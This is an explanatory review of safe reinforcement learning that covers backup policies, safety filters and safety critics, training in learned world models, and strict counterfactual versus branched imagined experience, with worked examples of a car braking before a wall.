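# Training backup policies for safe reinforcement learning on imagined and counterfactual experience

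## What is a backup policy, and why is it costly to train on real experience?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot arm, a car or a gas turbine. The agent tries actions, receives a score after each one, and gradually shifts towards those that score well. This is risky when an error can break the machine. One remedy is a backup policy, a second controller that takes over when the agent's next action looks dangerous and steers the system back to safety.

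Engineers can sometimes write a backup policy by hand. When they cannot, the agent has to learn it, which requires experience of situations close to an accident. Researchers have therefore turned to fitting a model of the environment to the real data they have and training the backup policy on its predictions.

### Reinforcement learning with a failure set

At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$, which contains everything that matters for what happens next. For a car driving at a wall, distance and speed are enough. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. In the usual formulation, described in *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019), the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected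 sum of rewards, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

To get there, many algorithms learn a value function. The most useful kind here is the Q-function: $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted sum of rewards that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves well afterwards. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, improves the estimate after every step:

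$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better one, computed from the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state. The small number $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the better one. Later methods rely on this update because it needs only one transition from the environment, the tuple $(s,a,r,s')$, and it does not matter which policy chose $a$.

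A sum of rewards represents safety poorly, because the rewards from many ordinary steps can outweigh the penalty for one crash. Researchers therefore add a failure set, the states that the system must never enter, such as a collision or a fall. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) encodes this set as a cost $c(s)$ that equals 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and ends the episode at the first failure. The agent then has to maximise reward while keeping its probability of failure below a chosen threshold.

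### Two policies and a filter

The two-policy design splits that problem in half. A task policy learns to earn reward and normally has control. A backup policy has the single job of avoiding the failure set. Between them and the environment sits a safety filter, and every step runs through the same cycle:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter estimates whether the system could still avoid failure after that action.
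3. If it could, the action goes through. If not, the backup policy supplies a different one.
4. The environment responds to whichever action the filter sent, and the agent stores the result.

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a "safety function" paired with a "backup policy" for industrial plants. They tested it on a simplified gas turbine, which yields more power at high output but may then start a humming in the combustion chamber that can wreck it. The architecture has changed little. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that checks the proposed action, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters choose the safe action closest to the proposed one instead of switching outright to the fallback policy. Switching is simpler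 and shows the quality of the backup policy most directly.

A backup policy can be very crude. Plisnier and colleagues stop a robot from driving off a table with a rule that turns it until it no longer faces the edge, and Hans and colleagues point out that an existing plant often has a cautious controller that will serve. One reason to train a backup policy is that for many tasks, such as controlling a robot hand from camera images, nobody has a rule to write down. Another is that a poor backup policy makes the safety filter more restrictive. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, trace much of the over-caution in these designs to the filter allowing an action only if the backup manoeuvre would succeed after it. With a poor backup policy, the filter has to stop the task policy early, even where the task policy would have stayed safe.

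### Safe now, and still recoverable

A car is driving straight at a wall at 10 m/s. It cannot steer, and full braking slows it by 5 m/s every second. Stopping from speed $v$ with braking $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, which here is $100/10 = 10$ metres. At 12 metres from the wall, the car can still stop with 2 metres to spare. At 9 metres, a crash is already certain, although a sensor that only detects collisions would not report a problem yet. Even under full braking, the car would hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 3 m/s.

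A state is recoverable if some policy can still keep the system out of the failure set. The car at 9 metres is outside the failure set but not recoverable. Hans and colleagues called such states "supercritical" and found that they made their turbine simulation especially difficult, because many states with a good current reward led inevitably to damage. Whether a position is recoverable also depends on the rest of the state, such as speed. Wang and colleagues computed the recoverable region for a small simulated car on a race track and found that it shrank inward from the track edges as speed rose, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

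The filter must therefore look one action ahead. Suppose it runs ten times a second and the car is 10.5 metres from the wall, which is recoverable. If the task policy proposes to coast and the filter allows it, the car will be 9.5 metres from the wall at the next decision, too close to stop, so the filter has to brake now.

Whether a state is recoverable also depends on the backup policy. Suppose the policy brakes at only 4 m/s² and so needs 12.5 metres to stop. A car 11 metres from the wall could still stop with harder braking, but not under this policy. Kim and colleagues use this narrower definition of recoverability, which requires the backup policy to keep the system out of failure for a fixed horizon and bring it to a set of states where it can remain indefinitely. For the car, that set is standstill in front of the wall. A better backup policy enlarges the region in which the task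 policy may move freely, by 2.5 metres of track in this example.

### Two kinds of safety critic

When the hazard is a wall and the braking ability is known, the filter can use the formula. Most problems have no such formula, so the agent instead learns a safety critic, a function that takes a state and an action and estimates how likely or how close failure is. Safety critics have two standard forms.

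One estimates the discounted probability of failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained it with an update that Thananjeyan and colleagues then took over:

$$Q_{\text{fail}}(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{fail}}(s',a')\big]$$

If the state is a failure, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the average value of the next state and action, multiplied by $\gamma$, where $a'$ is the action the policy takes in the next state. With $\gamma = 1$, the value is the probability of ever failing. The filter blocks any action whose value exceeds a threshold, and the backup policy learns to choose actions with low values.

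The definition depends on the policy that acts afterwards. If the data include the agent's early random behaviour, a careful action can look dangerous because a reckless one happened to follow it. To address this problem, Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic itself restricts.

The other form measures the worst margin over time. It needs a margin function $l(s)$ that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, usually a distance. The safety Bellman equation then reads:

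$$Q_{\text{margin}}(s,a) = \min\big\{\, l(s),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\text{margin}}(s',a') \,\big\}$$

The value of a state is the smaller of the current margin and the best worst-case margin achievable from the next state on. Because the equation does not add margins together, large margins at other times cannot offset a single bad one. For the car at 12 metres that brakes at once, the margin now is 12 and the value is 2, the room left when it stops. At 9 metres the value is −1, if metres beyond the wall count as negative. The sign of the value therefore shows whether the car can still avoid the wall. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, interpret a negative value to mean that the system will fail whatever it does. Hans and colleagues used an equation of this type in 2008, with the lowest future reward in place of the margin.

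The equation has a flaw as a learning rule. Any constant below the smallest possible margin also satisfies it, so a critic that starts out too gloomy can stay gloomy forever. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, brought a discounted version into reinforcement learning that has only one solution:

$$Q_{\text{margin}}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\, l(s),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\text{margin}}(s',a') \,\big\}$$

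Each round of updates now shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted one.

How close to 1 it has to be is easy to underrate. Take the doomed car at 9 metres again, under full braking, with ten steps a second:

| Discount factor | Discounted probability of failure | Discounted worst margin |
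|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 | +3.8 m |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | −0.3 m |
| 0.9995 | 0.99 | −0.96 m |
| 1 (no discount) | 1 | −1 m |

At 0.9 the margin critic would wave the car through. Wang and colleagues set 0.9995 in their race-car example.

The probability critic needs only a yes-or-no label for failure and handles chance naturally, but if its data contain no failures, predicting zero everywhere fits them perfectly. The margin critic needs a distance to failure, which someone has to define or learn, but it can also learn from near misses. For example, a car that stops 20 centimetres from a wall provides a useful measurement without crashing.

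### Real data are scarcest near failure

A backup policy is needed only near the edge of the recoverable region, since any policy is safe in the middle of an empty car park. An agent that learns only from real transitions has to spend time at 10.5 metres to learn which actions still save the car there, and it will sometimes choose the wrong one. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that learning to be safe means visiting unsafe states, so they let the agent fail first in a setting where failure is tolerable, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues start from recorded examples of failures, which people can stage under supervision. As an example of an unplanned failure, they describe a robot that tips over a milk carton in a fridge and can't collect more data until a person wipes up the mess.

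A good estimate also takes many samples, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of worst-margin methods. Wang and colleagues trained their race-car critic in a simulator and started episodes close to the boundary. With eight simulators in parallel, training took 6 to 12 hours. The critic still had a false-safe rate of 1.45 percent, meaning that it classed some doomed states as safe, and a false-unsafe rate of 5.9 percent. Nobody could repeat this training on a real track, because it would require repeatedly putting a moving car just short of a crash.

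A backup policy learned from little data is likely to make the agent more cautious. Hans and colleagues learned one backup policy for a turbine from a single demonstration of 324 transitions. The turbine suffered no damage, but the policy was less safe than it could have been, so the agent rejected actions sooner than necessary and explored a smaller area than it did with a hand-written backup.

A working filter makes the shortage worse. The better it keeps the agent away from the edge, the fewer real transitions come from there.

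### The missing outcomes of replaced actions

Suppose the car is 14 metres from the wall, the task policy proposes coasting, and an over-cautious filter brakes instead. Coasting for one step would have left the car 13 metres from the wall, with 3 metres to spare. Because the car braked, the log records only the result of braking, not what would have happened if it had coasted.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list four ways of recording such a step for training:

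| Name of the record | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | from the executed action | after the executed action |
| Adaption penalty | proposed | from the executed action, plus a penalty | after the executed action |
| Safe action | executed | from the executed action | after the executed action |
| Both | one penalty record and one safe-action record | as in each record | after the executed action |

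The last column never changes. This may be harmless for the task policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately store the proposed action with the result of the executed one, so that the task policy learns what happens when it proposes that action with the filter in place. But a safety critic trained on the same record would learn that coasting at the wall slows the car down. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic therefore learns from the executed action. This is a reason to log both actions when training both a task policy and a safety critic.

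Penalizing blocked actions only partly makes up for the missing experience. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that trained behind a filter without any feedback on blocked actions failed to learn the safety constraints. Once the filter was removed, these agents did worse than agents that had trained without one. A reward of −100 for each blocked action improved learning. But from such a penalty, an agent can learn only which actions the filter blocks, including any it blocks by mistake, and not what those actions would have done.

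When the critic wrongly allows an action, the agent takes it and fails or nearly fails, which provides data to correct the critic. But if the critic wrongly blocks an action, the agent never takes it, so the log never contains direct evidence of the mistake. The critic may still generalise from similar steps where the filter did not interfere, such as coasting at 16 metres, but the log lacks such steps near the edge of the recoverable region.

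### Learning with the help of a model

Everything so far has been model-free: the critic and the policies learn directly from real transitions. A model-based method also fits a function to those transitions that predicts the next state from a state and an action. For the car, such a learned model takes distance, speed and brake command, and returns distance and speed a tenth of a second later. The basic way of using it for training is Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990. It repeats a short loop:

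1. Act in the real environment and store the transitions.
2. Fit the model to everything stored so far.
3. Pick a state, choose an action, and let the model predict the next state.
4. Apply the ordinary learning update to this imagined transition, as if it were real, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. Return to the real environment with the improved policy.

Step 4 works because the updates above need only a state, an action, a next state and a reward, cost or margin, and the next state can be real or imagined. One real step can therefore support many updates on imagined steps, and imagined crashes cause no damage. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the loop to a filter and a task policy together, and Cao and Bansal's filters learn from the predictions of a model that works on camera images.

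A model can help with both data problems. In the model, training can start 10.5 metres from the wall any number of times, and after the filter has braked at 14 metres, the model can still predict what coasting would have led to. But these predictions are about the states and actions for which the model also has the least real data.

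## In what sense is imagined experience counterfactual?

Researchers often call a model's prediction counterfactual if it concerns something that could have happened but did not, such as coasting at a moment when the filter braked. They use the word for several ways of generating data, which differ in how much of the real event they keep.

### Rollouts, branches and strict counterfactuals

A rollout is a chain of imagined transitions in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. In a fresh rollout, the researcher or the model supplies the start state and the model samples the randomness, so the rollout need not match any real event. A branch starts from a state the agent actually visited and tries a different action, but the model still samples new randomness. A strict counterfactual also keeps the disturbance that occurred in the real step, such as a gust of wind.

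| | Start state | Action | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollout | chosen or generated | from a policy | newly drawn |
| Branch | from the record | changed | newly drawn |
| Strict counterfactual | from the record | changed | inferred from the record |

Papers that use the word "counterfactual" often mean branches. *Rollback* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual engines" for world models that return to a decision point and try other actions. The "counterfactual rollouts" in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) start from a recorded history, but the model samples everything after it. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) uses the word more loosely. Its method takes a recording and replaces the movement of an object that the agent was not influencing with movement from another recording.

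Most work on backup policies uses branches, sometimes fresh rollouts, and draws new randomness in both. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) run the policy in the model for ten steps from a state in the agent's log. This is the usual pattern, although they train a single cautious policy rather than two separate policies. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains its filter only inside the model, from start states chosen to be informative. Neither method infers which disturbance occurred in a recorded step.

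A branch and a strict counterfactual often give the same answer. They do so when nothing is random and the state is complete, because there is then no disturbance to keep. The braking car meets both conditions, and Thomas and colleagues assume them in their theory. The distinction matters when there is wind, ice or a hidden obstacle.

### Infer, change, predict

A strict counterfactual requires a structural causal model. For a single step, this is a fixed function $s' = f(s,a,u)$, where the noise $u$ stands for everything that affects the outcome apart from the state and the action. Once $u$ is known, nothing random remains. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, apply a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

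1. Infer the noise $u$ from the recorded state, action and next state.
2. Change the action.
3. Predict the next state again, using the new action and the inferred noise.

Suppose a vehicle's distance from a wall follows a simple rule:

$$\text{next distance} = \text{distance} + \text{action} + \text{gust}$$

The vehicle is 2 metres from the wall, moves 1 metre towards it and ends up 0.2 metres away. Without wind it would have ended 1 metre away, so the gust pushed it 0.8 metres towards the wall. Had the vehicle held still in the same gust, it would have ended 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 metres away. In a branch from the same state, the gust would be drawn anew, and a vehicle that held still would end about 2 metres away on average, if the wind averages zero.

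Strict counterfactuals could help a backup policy by letting it rehearse rare disturbances that really occurred. If gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a gust this strong towards the wall comes about once in 260 steps. The backup policy would meet one about that rarely in branches, which draw new gusts. With strict counterfactuals, it can try ten different actions against this gust straight away. The benefit is larger if the model underestimates how often violent gusts occur, because new draws would then almost never produce one.

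However, replaying only the near misses would distort the training data. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) proved that strict counterfactuals average out to the ordinary predictions if the causal model is right and the records are a fair sample. Near misses alone are not a fair sample, so a safety critic trained on them would treat violent gusts as common, and the filter would intervene too early. The policy must also choose its action without access to the inferred gust, because a real vehicle would not have that information in advance.

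The procedure requires a model with a noise variable to infer. As Lu and colleagues point out, a standard learned model takes only the state and action as input and returns a distribution over next states, so it has no such variable. The disturbance must also be one that the action would not have changed. A gust qualifies, but a swerve by another driver may not, if that driver was reacting to the car.

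Finally, the model has to predict the action's effect correctly, because any error ends up in the inferred noise. Suppose the vehicle's wheels slipped and the action moved it only 0.7 metres. Then the gust was −1.1, and holding still would have left the vehicle at 0.9 metres, not 1.2. The model attributed part of the wind's effect to the action, which makes holding still look safer than it was. Buesing and colleagues warn of this kind of over-optimism, which is especially dangerous in a backup policy.

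### Identical probabilities, opposite counterfactuals

In the gust example, only one value of the noise fits the record. Lu and colleagues proved more generally that if the next state always rises with the noise, whatever the action, the data determine the counterfactual even when nobody knows $f$. The proof matches outcomes by rank. Ending at 0.2 metres is among the worst 0.4 percent of outcomes for moving forward, so the counterfactual is the outcome at the same rank for holding still, which is 1.2 metres. Matching by rank is easiest for a single number such as distance.

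For an outcome such as "crash" or "no crash", many values of the noise can fit. Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle and can either brake or steer. Here are two causal models, each with one fair coin as its noise:

| Coin | Model A: brake | Model A: steer | Model B: brake | Model B: steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | crash | crash | crash | safe |
| Tails | safe | safe | safe | crash |

In both models, braking leads to a crash half the time, and so does steering. If the vehicle brakes and crashes, the coin must have landed heads. Steering would then have led to a crash under model A but avoided one under model B. We only see the result of one action in each real event, so even a million records would give the same 50 percent crash rate for each action under either model. Transition data alone therefore cannot determine what would have happened if the vehicle had steered.

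*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a similar example with four outcomes and proposes an assumption, counterfactual stability, to narrow the choice of model. Under this assumption, a new action can change the observed outcome to another only if it makes that other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. Braking and steering give the same outcome probabilities here, so switching between them cannot change the outcome, which rules out model B. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test such assumptions.

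An alternative is to compute the range of answers across all causal models that fit. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for this range. In one small example, an action leads to one state with probability 0.4 and to another with probability 0.6. After an observation from a different state, the counterfactual probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. Oberst and Sontag's model gave 0.35 and 0.65. The answer narrowed to exactly 0.4 and 0.6 under two added assumptions, stability and the condition that an outcome cannot become more likely in the counterfactual if it could have occurred but did not.

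The same team's follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), also accounts for the uncertainty in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. More data reduces that uncertainty, but it doesn't determine which of models A and B is correct.

The choice of causal model is important for claims about a single event, such as whether the agent caused a particular crash. It matters less for training a safety critic, because the probability of failure depends only on the transition probabilities. Across all the records of braking, model A implies that steering would have crashed in the half where braking crashed, and model B implies that it would have crashed in the other half. Both models give steering a 50 percent probability of crashing.

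### Counterfactually-Guided Policy Search

Buesing and colleagues used strict counterfactuals to train a policy. Their algorithm, Counterfactually-Guided Policy Search, repeats four steps:

1. Run a policy in the real environment and log the whole episode.
2. Infer the hidden noise, which they call the scenario, from the log.
3. Simulate new episodes in that scenario with different actions.
4. Adjust the policy towards the actions in the simulated episodes, giving more weight to those with high reward.

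An ordinary model-based method would invent the scenario in step 2. Buesing and colleagues expected inferring it to work better when the rules of an environment are easy to model but its scenarios are not.

They tested this on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10 × 10 grid. The agent cannot pull a box, so a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. At each step, noise gives each tile a 90 percent chance of looking empty, which hides most of the grid. The moves are deterministic, so the only noise to infer is the starting layout.

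The first experiment estimated how well three policies would do, using only logs from an agent that moved at random. The ordinary model often generated unsolvable layouts, so its estimates had large errors. When the model inferred the layout from the log, the error shrank as the model received more of the 50-step episode, and with the full episode the estimates were accurate. Importance sampling, a method that reweights logged episodes without a model, had relative errors above 0.8.

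For training, 64 copies of the agent collected real episodes. The algorithm inferred one layout from each episode and simulated ten new attempts at it. The resulting policy did better than a policy trained on invented layouts and one trained on layouts inferred from only the first observation. It also beat a model-free agent trained on the same amount of real data.

For these results, Buesing and colleagues gave their algorithm the true rules of the game, which the model-free agent did not have. The inference model also had access to the hidden layouts during training, and an expert policy helped choose the simulated actions. The experiment is good evidence that inferred layouts can work better than invented ones. But a backup policy in gusty wind would need a learned model of the dynamics and a way to infer a new disturbance at every step.

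### Keeping the noise in a learned model

Lu and colleagues trained one neural network to predict the next state from the state, action and noise, and another to recover the noise from the recorded outcome. They tested their method mainly on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, with added randomness. The method used 50 to 250 recorded trials of 20 steps each to generate the results of other actions under the inferred noise.

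A policy trained on the real and generated data scored higher than policies trained with three ordinary models, especially when there were few trials. Those models produced branches too, by simulating random actions from recorded states. But they also used a different type of network, so the gain may come from a better model rather than from keeping the noise.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by using the same learned model on both sides. It used Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random. The model is a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into the next frame. Used normally, it invents new obstacles. To keep the recorded obstacles instead, the researchers ran the generator backwards to find the noise that would have produced the recorded frame, then ran it forwards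 from that noise with a different action.

The agent learned by comparing the rewards of each real episode with those of three alternatives. If all four contain the same obstacles, the differences reflect the actions rather than luck. The table gives collisions per 100 obstacles over 15 training runs:

| Source of the alternatives | New obstacles (branches) | Same obstacles (strict counterfactuals) |
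|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 3.29 ± 0.36 |
| Learned model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 3.77 ± 1.15 |

The very large spread in the branches column suggests that a few runs failed badly, so keeping the noise seems mainly to have made training more reliable. The gap is about as large with the true simulator, so errors in the learned model do not explain it.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues also proved that, with exact counterfactuals, the choice between causal models such as A and B affects how much the learning signal varies but does not bias its average. Keeping the noise reduces this variation when luck shifts the results of all actions by similar amounts. This may not hold close to a wall, because the same gust can be harmless after one action and fatal after another. The dinosaur experiment trained a single policy for reward, so it does not show how much a separate backup policy would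 gain.

There is no need to infer the noise if the model also imagined the original event. In *Twin Rollouts*, Ma, Shi and Xu (2026) propose generating both versions of a video with the same noise, which is known exactly because the model sampled it. They have not yet reported experiments. The drawback for a backup policy is that the disturbances would be only as realistic as the model.

### Harm compared with a default policy

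In safe reinforcement learning, strict counterfactuals can also help determine how much a policy contributed to a crash. A common training method penalises violations of a safety constraint and keeps raising the penalty until they stop. If the agent starts in an irrecoverable state, violations are unavoidable, so the penalty grows without limit and training becomes unstable. Starting every episode well inside the recoverable region avoids this, but the agent then gets little experience near the region's edge.

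Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, therefore penalise only the damage that the learning policy adds. They adapted a definition from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, which compares an action with a default action. Let $V_\pi$ be the worst violation under the learning policy, and $V_\mu$ the worst violation that a default policy would have caused from the same state under the same disturbances. Leaving out discounting and averages over uncertain noise, the harm is

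$$H = \max\{\,0,\; V_\pi - \max(0, V_\mu)\,\}$$

The default policy serves as a backup policy. In the car example, the car approaches a wall at 10 m/s, the default is full braking, and impact speed measures the violation. At 12 metres from the wall, the default would have stopped the car in time, so the full impact speed of any crash counts as harm caused by the learning policy. At 9 metres, even the default hits the wall at about 3 m/s, so a policy that brakes fully causes no harm, and one that coasts into the wall at 10 m/s causes 7 m/s of harm. This connects harm to viability, the paper's term for recoverability, because the penalty is smaller when the default could have prevented less of the violation.

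During training, the method returns to every state the learning policy visited and simulates the default policy for four or five steps from there. It copies the random disturbances from the simulator, so it does not have to infer them. A learned value function estimates what would happen after those steps.

Vaskov and colleagues tested the method on a rover in a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip and on a truck that parks a trailer. The default policies braked, and the rover's also steered towards the middle of the corridor. They could not avoid a violation from 50 percent of the rover's starting states and 22 percent of the truck's. The extra simulation lengthened training by 5 percent for the rover and 25 percent for the truck.

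In the table, "stayed safe" is the share of the starts survived by the default policy that the learned policy also survived. "Caused harm" is the share of all starts in which the learned policy did worse than the default.

| Training constraint | Rover: stayed safe | Rover: caused harm | Truck: stayed safe | Truck: caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Behavior Specification (earlier method) | 96% | 6% | 93% | 18% |
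| Average comparison, by amount | 97% | 5% | 92% | 14% |
| Average comparison, yes or no | 98% | 3% | 93% | 18% |
| Harm, by amount | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
| Harm, yes or no | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

A harm constraint did best in both tasks, but the best version differed between them. The average comparison is the most informative baseline, because it also uses the default policy but compares average results without holding the disturbances fixed. Harm was 0 to 3 percentage points lower with the matching harm constraint than with this baseline. The two formulas also differ in another detail, so this small gain may not come entirely from holding the disturbances fixed. Most of the method's advantage over the earlier one could come from comparing with a default policy.

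Vaskov and colleagues trained the task policy and wrote the default policies by hand. They left learned default policies to future work and did not compare their method with safety filters.

A simulator can replay its random numbers, but the real world can't, so the problem of the two coins returns. If the default is to brake and the learning policy steers and crashes, the policy has caused no harm under model A but is entirely to blame under model B. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) deals with this by assuming a correlation between the results of the two actions, and recommends trying a range of values. Suppose a new action scores 1 point better than the default on average, and both results have a standard deviation of 1. By the paper's formula, the new action does worse than the default about 1 percent of the time if the correlation is 0.9, 24 percent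 if it is 0 and 30 percent if it is −0.9, even though the recorded data would look the same in all three cases.

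## How is a backup policy trained inside a learned model?

Training a backup policy on imagined transitions uses the Dyna loop with a few additions. Ordinary behaviour rarely comes close to failure, so the designer has to decide where imagined episodes start and what pushes the agent towards failure. The method also needs a definition of failure that applies to predicted states, and a way to judge when the backup policy is good enough to use on the real system.

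### The training loop

Most methods follow some version of this procedure:

1. Fit the model to all the real transitions collected so far.
2. Choose a start state for an imagined episode.
3. Propose an action, sometimes from the task policy and sometimes at random, and let the backup policy or filter respond.
4. Predict the next state with the model.
5. Label the predicted state as a failure or not, or compute its margin.
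6. Update the safety critic and the backup policy. Repeat steps 2 to 6 many times.
7. Test the result in new imagined episodes and continue training if it falls short.
8. Switch on the filter in the real environment, train the task policy behind it and record the transitions.
9. Return to step 1 with the larger dataset.

In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) ran an early version of this loop on Atari video games, with screen images as input. They trained a task policy, a separate backup policy and a safety critic inside a world model, then let the agent play with a safety filter to collect more data. The filter simulates the task policy for a number of steps and switches to the backup policy if a violation is too likely. It does not check whether the backup policy could still prevent the violation, so it has to simulate far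 enough ahead to leave time to react. For example, a car moving at a constant 10 m/s covers one metre per step at ten steps a second. If it needs 10 metres to stop, the simulation must run for more than 10 steps to reveal a crash while braking can still prevent it. Long simulations accumulate errors, so Goodall and Belardinelli used the safety critic to estimate what happens after the last simulated step.

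The start states in step 2 largely determine where the critic is accurate, because a neural network best fits the kinds of states that appear most often in its training data. If every imagined car starts at low speed, 100 metres from the wall, few episodes reach the edge of the recoverable region. Starting every car at 9 metres and 10 m/s makes them all crash, so the backup policy has no successful rescues to learn from.

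The proposals in step 3 matter most for a filter that adjusts the task policy's proposed action, because the filter's output depends on that action. A filter trained with only one task policy may fail with another. For a backup policy that takes over completely, the proposals mainly determine which situations it must recover from.

Step 5 is easy when sensors measure the state and failure means crossing a known limit. With camera images, this step usually requires a learned classifier. The test in step 7 can miss the model's errors because it uses the same model the policy was trained in. If the model overestimates how well the car brakes, a policy that brakes too late will pass. Real data from step 8 can correct such errors, but some methods skip steps 8 and 9 and train once on a fixed dataset.

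### Treating the unknown as a failure

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that runs the whole loop for systems with measured states. It needs a definition of the failure set and an initial batch of real transitions.

Its model consists of seven neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. With a technique called Infoprop, Dyna-SAuR separates this disagreement from ordinary randomness and expresses it as an entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out the prediction is. The model counts as certain about a state and action if $H$ is at most a threshold $\lambda_1$. The filter then has to keep the agent inside the set where the state is safe and the model is certain:

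$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe, certain}} = \{(s,a) : s \text{ is not a failure and } H(\hat{s}') \le \lambda_1\}$$

Here $\hat{s}'$ is the predicted next state. Leaving the certain region counts as a failure, just like a crash. A state is recoverable in this stricter sense if some policy can keep the imagined agent inside the set for the whole horizon with high probability.

If the car's data contained no speeds above 10 m/s, accelerating to 12 m/s would count as a failure even 200 metres from the wall, and the filter would limit the throttle as the car approached 10 m/s. This makes the first filter very cautious, but it also prevents the agent from exploiting predictions unsupported by data.

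Uncertainty can also build up over many steps that each look acceptable. Dyna-SAuR therefore sums the entropy along an episode and stops the episode when the total passes a second threshold. It does not penalise the filter for these stops, since a long episode is not in itself dangerous.

### A filter that corrects the action

Dyna-SAuR does not train a separate controller that takes over. It trains a filter policy, a network that looks at the state and sets a limit on the action. The safety filter then executes the allowed action closest to the task policy's proposal:

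$$a_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{a}\ \|a - a_{\text{proposed}}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top a \ge b$$

The allowed actions form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The vector $w$ sets the direction of the boundary and the number $b$ sets its position. The filter policy produces both from a single vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1:

$$w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1$$

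Every component of the action runs from −1 to 1, and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $w$. A short $u$ allows almost everything and a long one almost nothing. For a car with one action, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, the formula works out as follows:

| Filter output $u$ | Allowed actions | If the task policy proposes coasting (0) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | up to 0.8 | the car coasts |
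| −0.5 | up to 0 | the car coasts |
| −0.75 | up to −0.5 | the car brakes at half strength |
| −1 | only −1 | the car brakes fully |

In the last row, the filter fully determines the action, as a backup policy would. In the other rows, it changes the proposed action only as much as needed to meet the limit.

An earlier method, DH-RL, had the network output $w$ and $b$ directly. This makes learning harder, because doubling both gives the same boundary, and some boundaries miss the range of possible actions. With the new encoding, each $u$ stands for exactly one boundary, which always cuts through that range.

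A half-space is the right shape when the action affects the system linearly, and Eisele and colleagues leave other systems to future work. For example, a car heading straight for a post can safely steer hard left or hard right, but it can't safely go straight. No single cutoff on the steering angle allows both safe options and blocks the middle, so to keep the car safe, the filter must also block one of the safe directions.

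### Rewarding survival, penalising interference

The filter policy learns by reinforcement learning, with its own reward. It earns 1 for every imagined step inside the safe and certain set. On leaving the set it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −100 at the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, and the episode ends. If the agent survives for $T$ more steps, the discounted sum is

$$Q = \frac{1 - 2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

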